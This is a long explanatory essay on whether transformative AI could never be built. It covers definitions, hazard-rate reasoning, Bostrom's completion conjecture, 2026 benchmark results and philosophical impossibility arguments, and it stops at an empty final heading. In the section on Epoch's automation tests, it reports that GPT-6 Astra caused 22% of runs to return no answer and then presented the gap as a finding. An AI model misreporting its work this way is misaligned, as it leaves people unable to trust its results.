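# Ways transformative AI might never be built

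## What "transformative AI" and "never" mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Most people who write about it ask when it will arrive, and a smaller number ask whether it ever will. Some philosophers think machines cannot match human thought. Other writers expect chips, electricity or data to run out first, or think economic obstacles will keep AI from having such large effects. Others fear that a war or a pandemic will end industrial civilization before anyone builds it. People could also decide to stop developing it, through a treaty or a pause that nobody ever lifts. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people mean by "transformative" and "never".

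### Effects and abilities

The term "transformative AI" comes from the American grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave it two definitions. The rough one is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed one covers AI of any of these kinds:

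- systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition;
- systems that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, at about the cost of a human worker;
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

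Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other.

The definition requires more change than readers tend to assume. An AI that mattered as much as the internet would not qualify. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds so similar to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four published versions of the definition and found all of them somewhat ambiguous about how much change is enough.

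Two related terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, are defined by what a system can do rather than by its effect on the world. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Researchers' exact definitions of AGI differ. Tom Davidson, writing for Open Philanthropy, also required that the AI cost no more than a human doing the same work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses psychologists' tests for people to compare AI systems with a well-educated adult, and a score of 100% means AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems tested in 2025 fell short because this standard requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and they had serious gaps, including in long-term memory.

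In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its executives suggested that the model could mark the arrival of AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. When journalists asked whether this was a formal declaration, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who quotes the remark in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, thinks the term has become marketing. Researchers also disagree about what counts as AGI. Musser interviewed two of them for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, which he describes as barely articulate but already general. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. The two could agree on everything Astra does and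 still disagree about whether AGI exists. So "AGI will never be built" may already be false, or may still be open, depending on which abilities one requires.

Defining transformative AI by its effects avoids that dispute but has its own problems. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, uses observed economic impact as the criterion. By that definition, very capable AI could exist for decades without counting as transformative if other bottlenecks held growth down. AI could also be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky imagined systems that speed up science as much as the industrial revolution sped up technology, yet lack many ordinary human abilities.

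The rough and detailed definitions differ on a system that somebody builds but does not release. Suppose a company finishes an AI that could replace its scientists but keeps it on its own servers, and the wider economy carries on as before. The company has built transformative AI under the detailed definition, which concerns what systems can do, but nothing transformative has happened under the rough one. The detailed definition is better suited to a question about what gets built. It also matches the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. The difference matters for policy because a system covered only by a law against release would still exist and could be used after a leak or a change of policy, whereas a law against training such systems, if it worked, would prevent them from being built.

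### Not soon, not this century, never

"Not soon" is a claim about a date. A reader could fully accept the title claim of Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders's paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, and still expect such AI by 2100. Forecasts from people who take AI more seriously are usually about dates too. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within 20 years of 2016, Davidson's framework estimates the probability of AGI by a given year, and surveys of researchers generally ask for a year. We can infer very little from such forecasts about whether transformative AI will ever be built, because a 10% chance by 2036 is compatible with both near-certainty by 2100 and a 90% chance that it never comes.

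"Not this century" is also only a claim about timing, though it puts the date too far off for anyone to plan for. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Karnofsky quotes as an example of scepticism, said that AI that turns evil might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Ng was dismissing it as a present worry, and did not say it would never happen.

"Never" means at no time before human civilization ends. Bostrom suggests that people who doubt a future technology should ask whether they think it is ultimately infeasible or only that it will take longer than, say, 50 years. Someone who thinks 50 years is too short might accept 200, or 10,000. Difficulty alone rarely justifies "never". If a technology requires a great many hard steps, each of which people could manage, the right conclusion is that it will take a long time. Difficulty could prevent it permanently only if the work could not be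 divided into manageable steps. Bostrom's example is a system so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build it by trial and error, or test its parts separately. Bostrom was writing about advanced technology in general, and conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible, provided research does not effectively cease. Whether or not one accepts that conjecture, showing that a technology will be delayed, even for a very long time, does not show that it will never be built.

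### The hazard rate

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, makes this distinction exact. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Here, the event is someone building transformative AI for the first time.

If the hazard is 1% a year, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 0.99, the chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. Multiplying many numbers slightly below one gives almost the same answer as adding up the small hazards and taking an exponential. With continuous time the match is exact, and Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, give the standard formula:

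P(it has not happened by year t) = exp(−H(t))

H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the sum of all the yearly hazards from now until year t. Letting t run on without limit gives

P(never) = exp(−H)

where H is the hazard summed over all future time. If that sum is infinite, the chance of "never" is zero. If it is finite, "never" has a real chance, which statisticians call the cure fraction, after the patients whose disease does not come back. The formula is the same for any event that can happen only once. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, applies the reasoning to anything that has to last, from a civilization to the data on a hard drive, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply it to catastrophes that would end humanity's prospects.

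If the hazard is a constant 1% a year, the summed hazard H is 1 after 100 years, and the chance that nobody has built transformative AI is exp(−1), or 37%. After 1,000 years H is 10, and the chance is 0.005%. H grows without limit, so the chance of "never" is zero.

Suppose instead that the hazard starts at 5% a year and falls as 0.05/(1 + t/20)². It is 1.25% after 20 years and about 0.14% after 100. The total over all time is 0.05 × 20 = 1, and exp(−1) again gives 37%, but this time that is the chance that transformative AI is never built. In Eubanks's way of picturing such a sum, an endless future at this falling hazard carries the same total risk as 20 years at the starting rate.

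| Hazard in year t | No transformative AI after 20 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 82% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.05/(1 + t/20)² | 61% | 43% | 38% | 37% |
| 0.05/(1 + t/20) | 50% | 17% | 2% | 0 |

In the bottom row, the hazard falls toward zero, but too slowly to leave any chance of "never", because its sum over the years still grows without limit. Eubanks shows where the boundary lies. A hazard that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of years, falls too slowly, but "never" becomes possible if n is raised to any power above one. Even then, adding a small constant risk would remove that possibility. If one hidden laboratory always had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of building transformative AI, the probability of "never" in the middle row would drop from 37% to zero, though the wait might run to thousands of years.

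The top two rows are close together after a century, at 37% and 43%. A historian in 2126 who saw no transformative AI would have almost no evidence for preferring one to the other, yet their implications for "never" are completely different. Demographers have had a milder version of this problem with the very old. The risk of death climbs until at least age 105, so models fitted to people of about 100 predict that it climbs indefinitely. Verified records of people past 110 show it levelling off, and Belzile and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust extrapolations from 100 to 120. Demographers had some records from those ages, but no comparable records exist for transformative AI, so a hazard rate here only expresses someone's credence, meaning how probable they think a claim is. It is still useful because anyone who gives "never" a sizeable probability then has to explain why the hazard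 should fall fast enough.

Transformative AI may never be built because it was impossible all along. *No cure for cure models* describes medical statistics models with a similar structure, in which a hidden part of the population is immune and everyone else faces an ordinary hazard. Suppose someone gives a 10% credence to the view that machines cannot do it, and otherwise expects a constant 1% chance each year. The chance of a century without transformative AI is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.37, or 43%. After such a century, the person's credence in impossibility should have risen from 10% to 23%. Their estimate of the hazard falls with each year that passes without success, even if nothing else changes.

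Civilization may also end, which would stop the sum and so gives "never" some probability even at a constant hazard. If AI arrives at a rate a and civilization ends at a rate c, the chance that the end comes first is c/(a + c). With 1% a year for AI and 0.1% for the end of civilization, that is 9%. Natural disasters add very little to this chance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the rate of human extinction from natural disasters below one in 870,000 a year. With AI still at 1% a year, the resulting chance of "never" is less than one in 8,700, so nearly all of the probability on this path must come from disasters that people cause.

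### What a stop does to the sum

A stop is any event or rule that halts progress toward transformative AI, for however long. While a complete stop lasts, the hazard, or yearly chance of arrival, is zero. If a treaty halts all work for a century and then lapses, returning the hazard to 1% a year, arrival is delayed by a hundred years. The treaty subtracts 1 from the sum of the hazard over all future years, but that sum is still infinite, so the chance of "never" remains zero. A leaky ban that permanently cuts the hazard to 0.01% a year also leaves that chance at zero, though it raises the average wait from 100 years to 10,000.

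A delay can prevent transformative AI only if civilization ends during the delay. At the 0.1% yearly risk used above, the century-long treaty raises the chance of "never" from 9% to about 18%.

If only a decision prevents a technology from being built, that decision has to be much stronger. Bostrom writes that giving up a technology would have to bind every country and every underground movement, and then last for tens of thousands of years and beyond without being overturned. A ban also has a hazard rate, the yearly chance that it breaks. If that chance stays at 1%, the ban has a 0.005% chance of lasting a thousand years. Assessing any proposed route to "never" therefore requires finding out both whether it stops progress and whether the stop lasts.

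## The view that it will be built sooner or later

The usual reply to the claim that transformative AI might never be built is that people eventually build whatever is possible and useful enough. Bostrom gave the most general version of this argument in *The Future of Humanity*, applying it to all technology, including AI.

### The completion conjecture

Bostrom claims that if technological development continues on a broad front, people will in the long run obtain most of the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. By a possible technology, he means one that is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Under his bolder technological completion conjecture, people will obtain all of these capabilities as long as scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease".

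The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, leaves out the words "important basic" and so covers every capability that the laws of physics allow. That version is much harder to defend, because nobody has a reason to do most of what physics allows, such as building a life-size copy of Venice in Antarctica.

Bostrom argues that research funding affects when capabilities arrive and in what order, but not which ones eventually arrive. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines where the piles rise first, but the box eventually fills if they keep pouring. A capability that nobody prioritizes can still arrive, either because work elsewhere opens an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

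Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that even endless effort would not achieve it. Another might depend on one particular technology that people could develop but never do, even though other research continues.

Applied to AI, the argument needs three premises:

1. Research and development never effectively cease.
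2. Transformative AI is physically possible and counts as an important basic capability.
3. The completion conjecture is true.

Anyone who thinks transformative AI will never be built has to reject at least one of these. People who think machines cannot match human thought reject the claim that it is possible, and people who expect a war to end industrial civilization for good reject the claim that research continues. Someone who expects a lasting ban on AI alone can accept both claims, since physics, medicine and the rest of engineering would go on, but has to reject the conjecture itself.

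### Four families of futures

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families. One of them is posthumanity, in which a civilization meets at least one of several conditions. These include a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, a large share of people whose mental abilities far exceed the current human maximum, and any other change of similar size. A world without transformative AI could fit into any of the four families, though it fits some more easily than others.

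| Family | What happens | How transformative AI could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out and leaves no successor | The end comes before anyone builds it |
| Recurrent collapse | Civilization falls and recovers again and again | Every recovery stops short of it |
| Plateau | Technology levels off, at today's level or somewhat higher | The plateau lies below it |
| Posthumanity | Technology changes the human condition fundamentally | Some other technology, such as biotechnology, brings the change |

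Extinction is the simplest case because it is permanent. Recurrent collapse is much harder to sustain. Something would have to bring down every advanced civilization without ever killing everyone, and every later civilization would have to fail to learn how to counteract it. As with the hazard rate, Bostrom points out that if each cycle has some chance of breaking the pattern, the pattern will eventually end unless that chance shrinks fast enough. If each cycle had a 4% chance of producing transformative AI and a 1% chance of ending in extinction, extinction would come before transformative AI one time in five.

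Bostrom thinks a plateau at today's level is implausible, because it would mean that technology had reached its final state during a period of exceptionally fast change. A somewhat higher plateau would need a cause, such as complexity that defeats trial and error. Bostrom replies that such barriers would have to block every route to posthumanity, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, which seems unlikely. This reply is weaker when the question is only about AI, because a barrier could block AI and leave the other routes open. People might then live for 500 years in a world where nobody ever built transformative AI.

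### The brain, the rivals and the record

The conjecture is about technology in general, so anyone applying it to AI must also show that transformative AI is possible and that people will keep wanting it. The standard evidence that it is possible is the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can draw 700. Ordinary matter can therefore be arranged to produce general intelligence on very little power, and evolution did this without a designer.

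Bostrom describes "uploading", which would reproduce a brain in software and need relatively little theory. Technicians would scan preserved brain tissue slice by slice. Software would reconstruct the network of neurons from the images and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a powerful computer would run the result. Sharper scans and more computing power could make up for a poorer understanding of the brain. Each step is hard, but engineers could work on them separately, so the difficulty is only a reason to expect delay. Once one upload worked, people could copy it as fast as they could supply hardware. If the copies were cheap enough, they would meet the part of Karnofsky's definition about doing most of the world's jobs.

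As Bostrom concedes in a note, uploading presupposes that a computer could match a brain's intelligence, and the existence of brains does not settle that. A natural example also does not show people how to build an artificial version. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, but engineers have spent decades trying to build a fusion power station.

Many organisations in several countries have their own reasons to build more capable AI. Suppose 20 organisations each have a 0.5% chance per year of building transformative AI. Together they have about a 10% chance per year, so the average wait is about ten years. If 19 of them give up, the average wait grows to 200 years, but the chance that it is never built is still zero as long as the last one keeps trying. This assumes that the 20 succeed or fail independently, but a war, a treaty or a shortage of chips could stop them all at once.

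In a 2015 article on technological determinism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe explained why a single country's refusal to adopt a technology might not matter. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Critics mostly use the term as a put-down, but Dafoe proposed a mechanism for the view, which he called "military–economic adaptationism". Societies differ in the technologies they take up, and they compete in war and trade. Those that adopt useful technology gain wealth and power, and the others copy them or lose ground. Competition thus confines societies to a few paths, whatever the people in any one society would prefer. Dafoe leaves room for the opposing school, which stresses how people's choices shape technology. Which view holds depends largely on scale, since choices may explain one invention or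 one decade, while competition explains the pattern across many societies and long periods.

In a shorter essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom similarly argues that when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. This seems to apply to AI. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, compare AI with electricity, which changed armed forces through its many uses rather than as a single weapon. They argue that such technologies favour militaries that can draw on a strong industrial base. If so, a government that wants AI's military benefits also has a reason to want a large AI industry.

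Competition of this kind rewards immediate benefits, so it pushes people toward transformative AI only if the steps along the way are useful in themselves. Current AI seems to meet this condition, since companies already sell it. Competition also does not protect builders from a technology that ends up harming them, and governments that foresaw such harm would have a reason to hold back together.

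The last supporting argument is that knowledge builds up. Bostrom defines technology as useful information that people can pass on. A tractor is an object, and the technology is the knowledge of how to make tractors. Destroying every data centre in the world would set AI back severely, but the technology would survive wherever the papers, the code and people who understood them survived. Some regions have stagnated or gone backward for long periods, but Bostrom notes that every collapse in history was local, so other societies could carry on. Published AI research is stored on computers all over the world, and erasing it would probably take a global disaster. Unpublished methods and skills that people learn only by practice are easier to lose, but even then, people who tried again would know that the technology had worked once.

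### How little distance may remain

An argument that transformative AI will be built eventually does not depend on how soon that happens. The timing still affects the chance that it will never be built, because anything that prevents it has to take effect before somebody builds it.

By late 2026 AI models were scoring near the maximum on many of the tests that researchers had designed to be hard for them. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a player can explore and solve unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, said that the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. AI has also proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. OpenAI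 reported a lower score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

A single test stops being informative once models reach its maximum score. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous high. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier pace. The overall score can hide differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* split the index by subject and found that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed the older Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering,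 by 164 to 167. The index also doesn't define a score for transformative AI, so it can't be used to work out how many points remain.

The Remote Labor Index tests work closer to what an employer would pay for. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a very large gain for 13 months, though the best model still falls short on nearly six projects in ten. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than many jobs, since a freelancer can do them remotely and usually from a written brief.

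Epoch also tested the models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave them tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standard they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%, which Hong and colleagues still count as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate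 that step.

Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that, among newer models, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Capabilities Index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research work they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses in judgement matter a great deal for a system that is supposed to do science without human help.

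Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He says this definition leaves out most jobs, because computer work is only one of the many tasks they involve.

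These results fall short of transformative AI under both of Karnofsky's definitions, and the remaining gaps could take longer to close than the recent pace suggests. But the results make one way the conjecture could fail look less likely. Bostrom's example of a permanent technical obstacle was a system nobody could build by trial and error, and AI developers have come this far largely by trial and error. The results also make a high near-term hazard more plausible. If the hazard were 10% a year, the chance of 20 years without transformative AI would be only about 12%, and a treaty that took two decades to negotiate would probably come too late.

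### "Possible" does not entail "built"

The conjecture applies only if research continues. It gives no reason to think that research will continue, so it is not evidence against a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ending research for good. Someone can accept the conjecture in full and still give 20% credence to such a disaster happening before transformative AI is built.

Research could also dwindle without ever stopping. The box in Bostrom's comparison has a finite volume, but endless pouring might still not fill it if the stream keeps getting thinner. If research effort halved every 50 years, all future work would equal about 72 years at today's rate, and transformative AI might need more than that. The conjecture avoids this objection only if "effectively cease" covers a slow decline as well as a halt, which would make its condition much harder to meet than it first appears.

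The historical support is also less solid than it looks. The conjecture has no deadline, so its defenders can say that any abandoned technology is only delayed. Successful inventions are far easier to count than possible ones that nobody pursued. Rapid technological change is only a few centuries old, a short record for judging what people will do over tens of thousands of years.

A ban on AI alone is the hardest case for the conjecture, because other research would continue and the conjecture's condition would still be met, yet an enforced law could keep this one capability from being developed. To conclude that the ban must eventually end, one needs a motive for ending it. The importance of a capability doesn't guarantee such a motive, since people can regard something as both important and unwelcome. Dafoe's account of competition provides one, because as long as rivals exist, each has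 to worry that another will go ahead. The inevitability of AI then depends on the rivalry lasting. Bostrom considers a world order with only one independent agent at the top, which he calls a singleton. It would have no outside competitor, and new surveillance technology might also protect it from revolt.

However, Bostrom notes that the means of enforcing a permanent halt to technological development in general might themselves transform the human condition. This applies to AI too, because Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI includes AI-based surveillance if its effects are large enough. A world government that relied on AI to watch every laboratory for thousands of years might already have built the technology it was trying to prevent. A ban avoids this problem only if people can enforce it with much weaker tools, for example by inspecting the few factories that make advanced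 chips.

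## The view that machines cannot match human intelligence

Bostrom's completion conjecture covers only capabilities that are possible, and some philosophers, physicists and cognitive scientists think that a machine with human intelligence is not one of them. If they are right, the hazard rate for AGI is always zero. Some hold that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can calculate. Others accept that a computer could match it in principle, but think nobody could ever write or train the program. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts many such arguments about language models. A surprising number amount to the claim that no feasible amount of data would be enough to learn from, even when their proponents seem to claim something stronger.

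### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, there is a true sentence that F cannot prove. He showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, it would contradict itself. Since F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

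The philosopher J. R. Lucas drew a conclusion about minds from this in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it in two books. The argument runs as follows:

1. Any computer program that proves theorems is equivalent to some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. Therefore no program can match a human mathematician.

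The weak point is the claim that a mathematician can see that G is true. The mathematician can prove only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent, and nobody would know this about a program complicated enough to reproduce all of a person's mathematical ability. Alan Turing had answered arguments of this kind before Lucas published. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes him pointing out that they assume a machine that never makes errors, which intelligence does not require.

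Penrose's wording allows this reply. *Paradigms for computation*, an essay on how ideas about computing have changed, quotes his conclusion that mathematicians are not using "a knowably sound calculation procedure". A sound procedure proves only true statements. Mathematicians could still be following a procedure that sometimes proves something false, or one that is sound although nobody can know it.

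Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would rule out only machines equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that human thought may be a computational process of some other kind. In that case, engineers might build a device that uses the same physics as the brain, and the argument would be a reason to expect a long delay.

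### Skill and the body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and its 1992 successor, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption that intelligence consists of applying rules to facts. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an experienced driver responds to the road without consulting any rule. Anyone who tried to write down the experienced driver's rules would need more rules for when to apply them, and then rules for those. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and an upbringing, which determine what matters to them in a situation. A computer with only facts and rules has none of these, so he concluded that it could not be intelligent in the way people are.

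This was a good criticism of the programs researchers then wrote by hand. It has less force against systems that learn, because nobody has to state the rules. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) describes how the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any human games to copy. It played roughly 200 million games against itself and found moves that surprised the best human players.

Sublime also gives an example that supports Dreyfus. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, beat top players but at first could not cope with maps it had not trained on, which even weak human players manage easily. Sublime concludes that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, but this applies to only one method, which a better one could replace. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) likewise finds that current models still cannot learn as humans do, and proposes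 a design meant to achieve this by switching between learning by watching and learning by acting.

Dreyfus's argument implies that machines will never match human intelligence only if one adds that no machine could ever acquire bodily know-how. Landgrebe and Smith come close to this claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), arguing that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness, so nobody could ever supply data to train a machine on it. But a robot can produce its own data by trying things, much as AlphaGo Zero produced its own games by playing against itself. Physical trials are slow and break equipment, so there is reason to expect robots to lag behind software, perhaps by a long way.

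### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have a more general argument, which they first published as a book in 2022. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition, keep its central claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their reasoning has three premises:

- The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human mind and brain in software.
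- Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
- The mind and brain form a complex system, which no mathematics can model well enough.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean one that keeps changing, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts, so no fixed set of equations captures it. Mathematics can still give a partial picture. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare the best a machine could do to a weather forecast, which partly emulates the weather.

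In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith base the argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5% a round, and over many rounds almost every player loses nearly all their wealth. Machine learning depends on new data coming from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so good results on past data do not guarantee good results in the future.

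*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) probably gives the best reply, distinguishing between having no known way to model complex systems and there being no possible way. Landgrebe and Smith assert that modelling them is impossible, but their evidence shows only that no way is known. They have no proof comparable to Turing's, which showed that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They rely partly on the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, and partly on how large the necessary discovery would be. In *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (University at Buffalo, 2022), Smith says it would have to be more significant than the invention of calculus. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

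Rapaport also rejects the premise that AGI requires emulating a brain, since a system only has to perform within the range of human ability and can do so by different means. People themselves get by with incomplete models of the world. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, whereas Rapaport would compare their serious accidents with those of human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In the same month, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly cite this as trouble with an unfamiliar situation, but it falls far short of showing that the task is impossible.

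Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they also have to explain why a computer could not simulate the brain as it would any other physical object. They answer that nobody could measure the starting state of some 10²⁶ particles, and that even an exact simulation would follow only one of the many paths a brain might take, so it would not be a predictive model. The measurement problem is a serious obstacle to copying a particular brain. But the argument about prediction concedes that an exact simulation would follow a path a human brain might take. Such a simulation would do what a human might do, and that is human-level intelligence even if the simulation could not predict any particular person's behavior.

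### A proof that learning is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking is a form of computation and that a program for it could exist. It argues that finding this program by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time and data needed grow unrealistically fast as the situations the program must handle become more complex.

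They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, coded as a string of n zeros and ones, with something a human might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

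P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a human might show in situation s, so random guessing succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|. If humans might show two of ten possible behaviours, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. With situations 100 digits long (n = 100) and a margin of 1/n², Dr. Ingenia would need a success rate of only 20.01%. Her method also does not have to succeed every time.

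To prove that this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Telling which is true sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is intractable. The proof then goes as follows:

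1. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect predictor exists. If it does not, there is almost certainly none.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists.

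Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human in casual use but will go wrong in exponentially many situations.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the step that feeds in the samples. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learned human behaviour well might still fail on the strange distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance, and that would not be a contradiction. The proof shows that for every learning method there is some pattern it cannot learn, which computer scientists already knew. To rule out machines learning human behaviour, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that it is such a pattern.

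Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks have done this since 2012. It would even imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

The proof would be hard to repair. Someone would need to define human behaviour mathematically, and that behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof would also have to cover learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit that structure, as those of some neural networks suit images. Alternatively, someone could look for a part of human behaviour that nobody could learn. Messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key would qualify, but failing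 to predict them would not count as a lack of intelligence. Guerzhoy published the objection in 2026 in the same journal as the original paper. He claims only that nobody has proved that learning AGI is intractable, not that it is tractable.

In the 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then either a standard assumption of complexity theory is wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument counts against the general claim that minds are infeasible to produce, but it has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not have to copy an existing target.

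### What the 2026 proofs change

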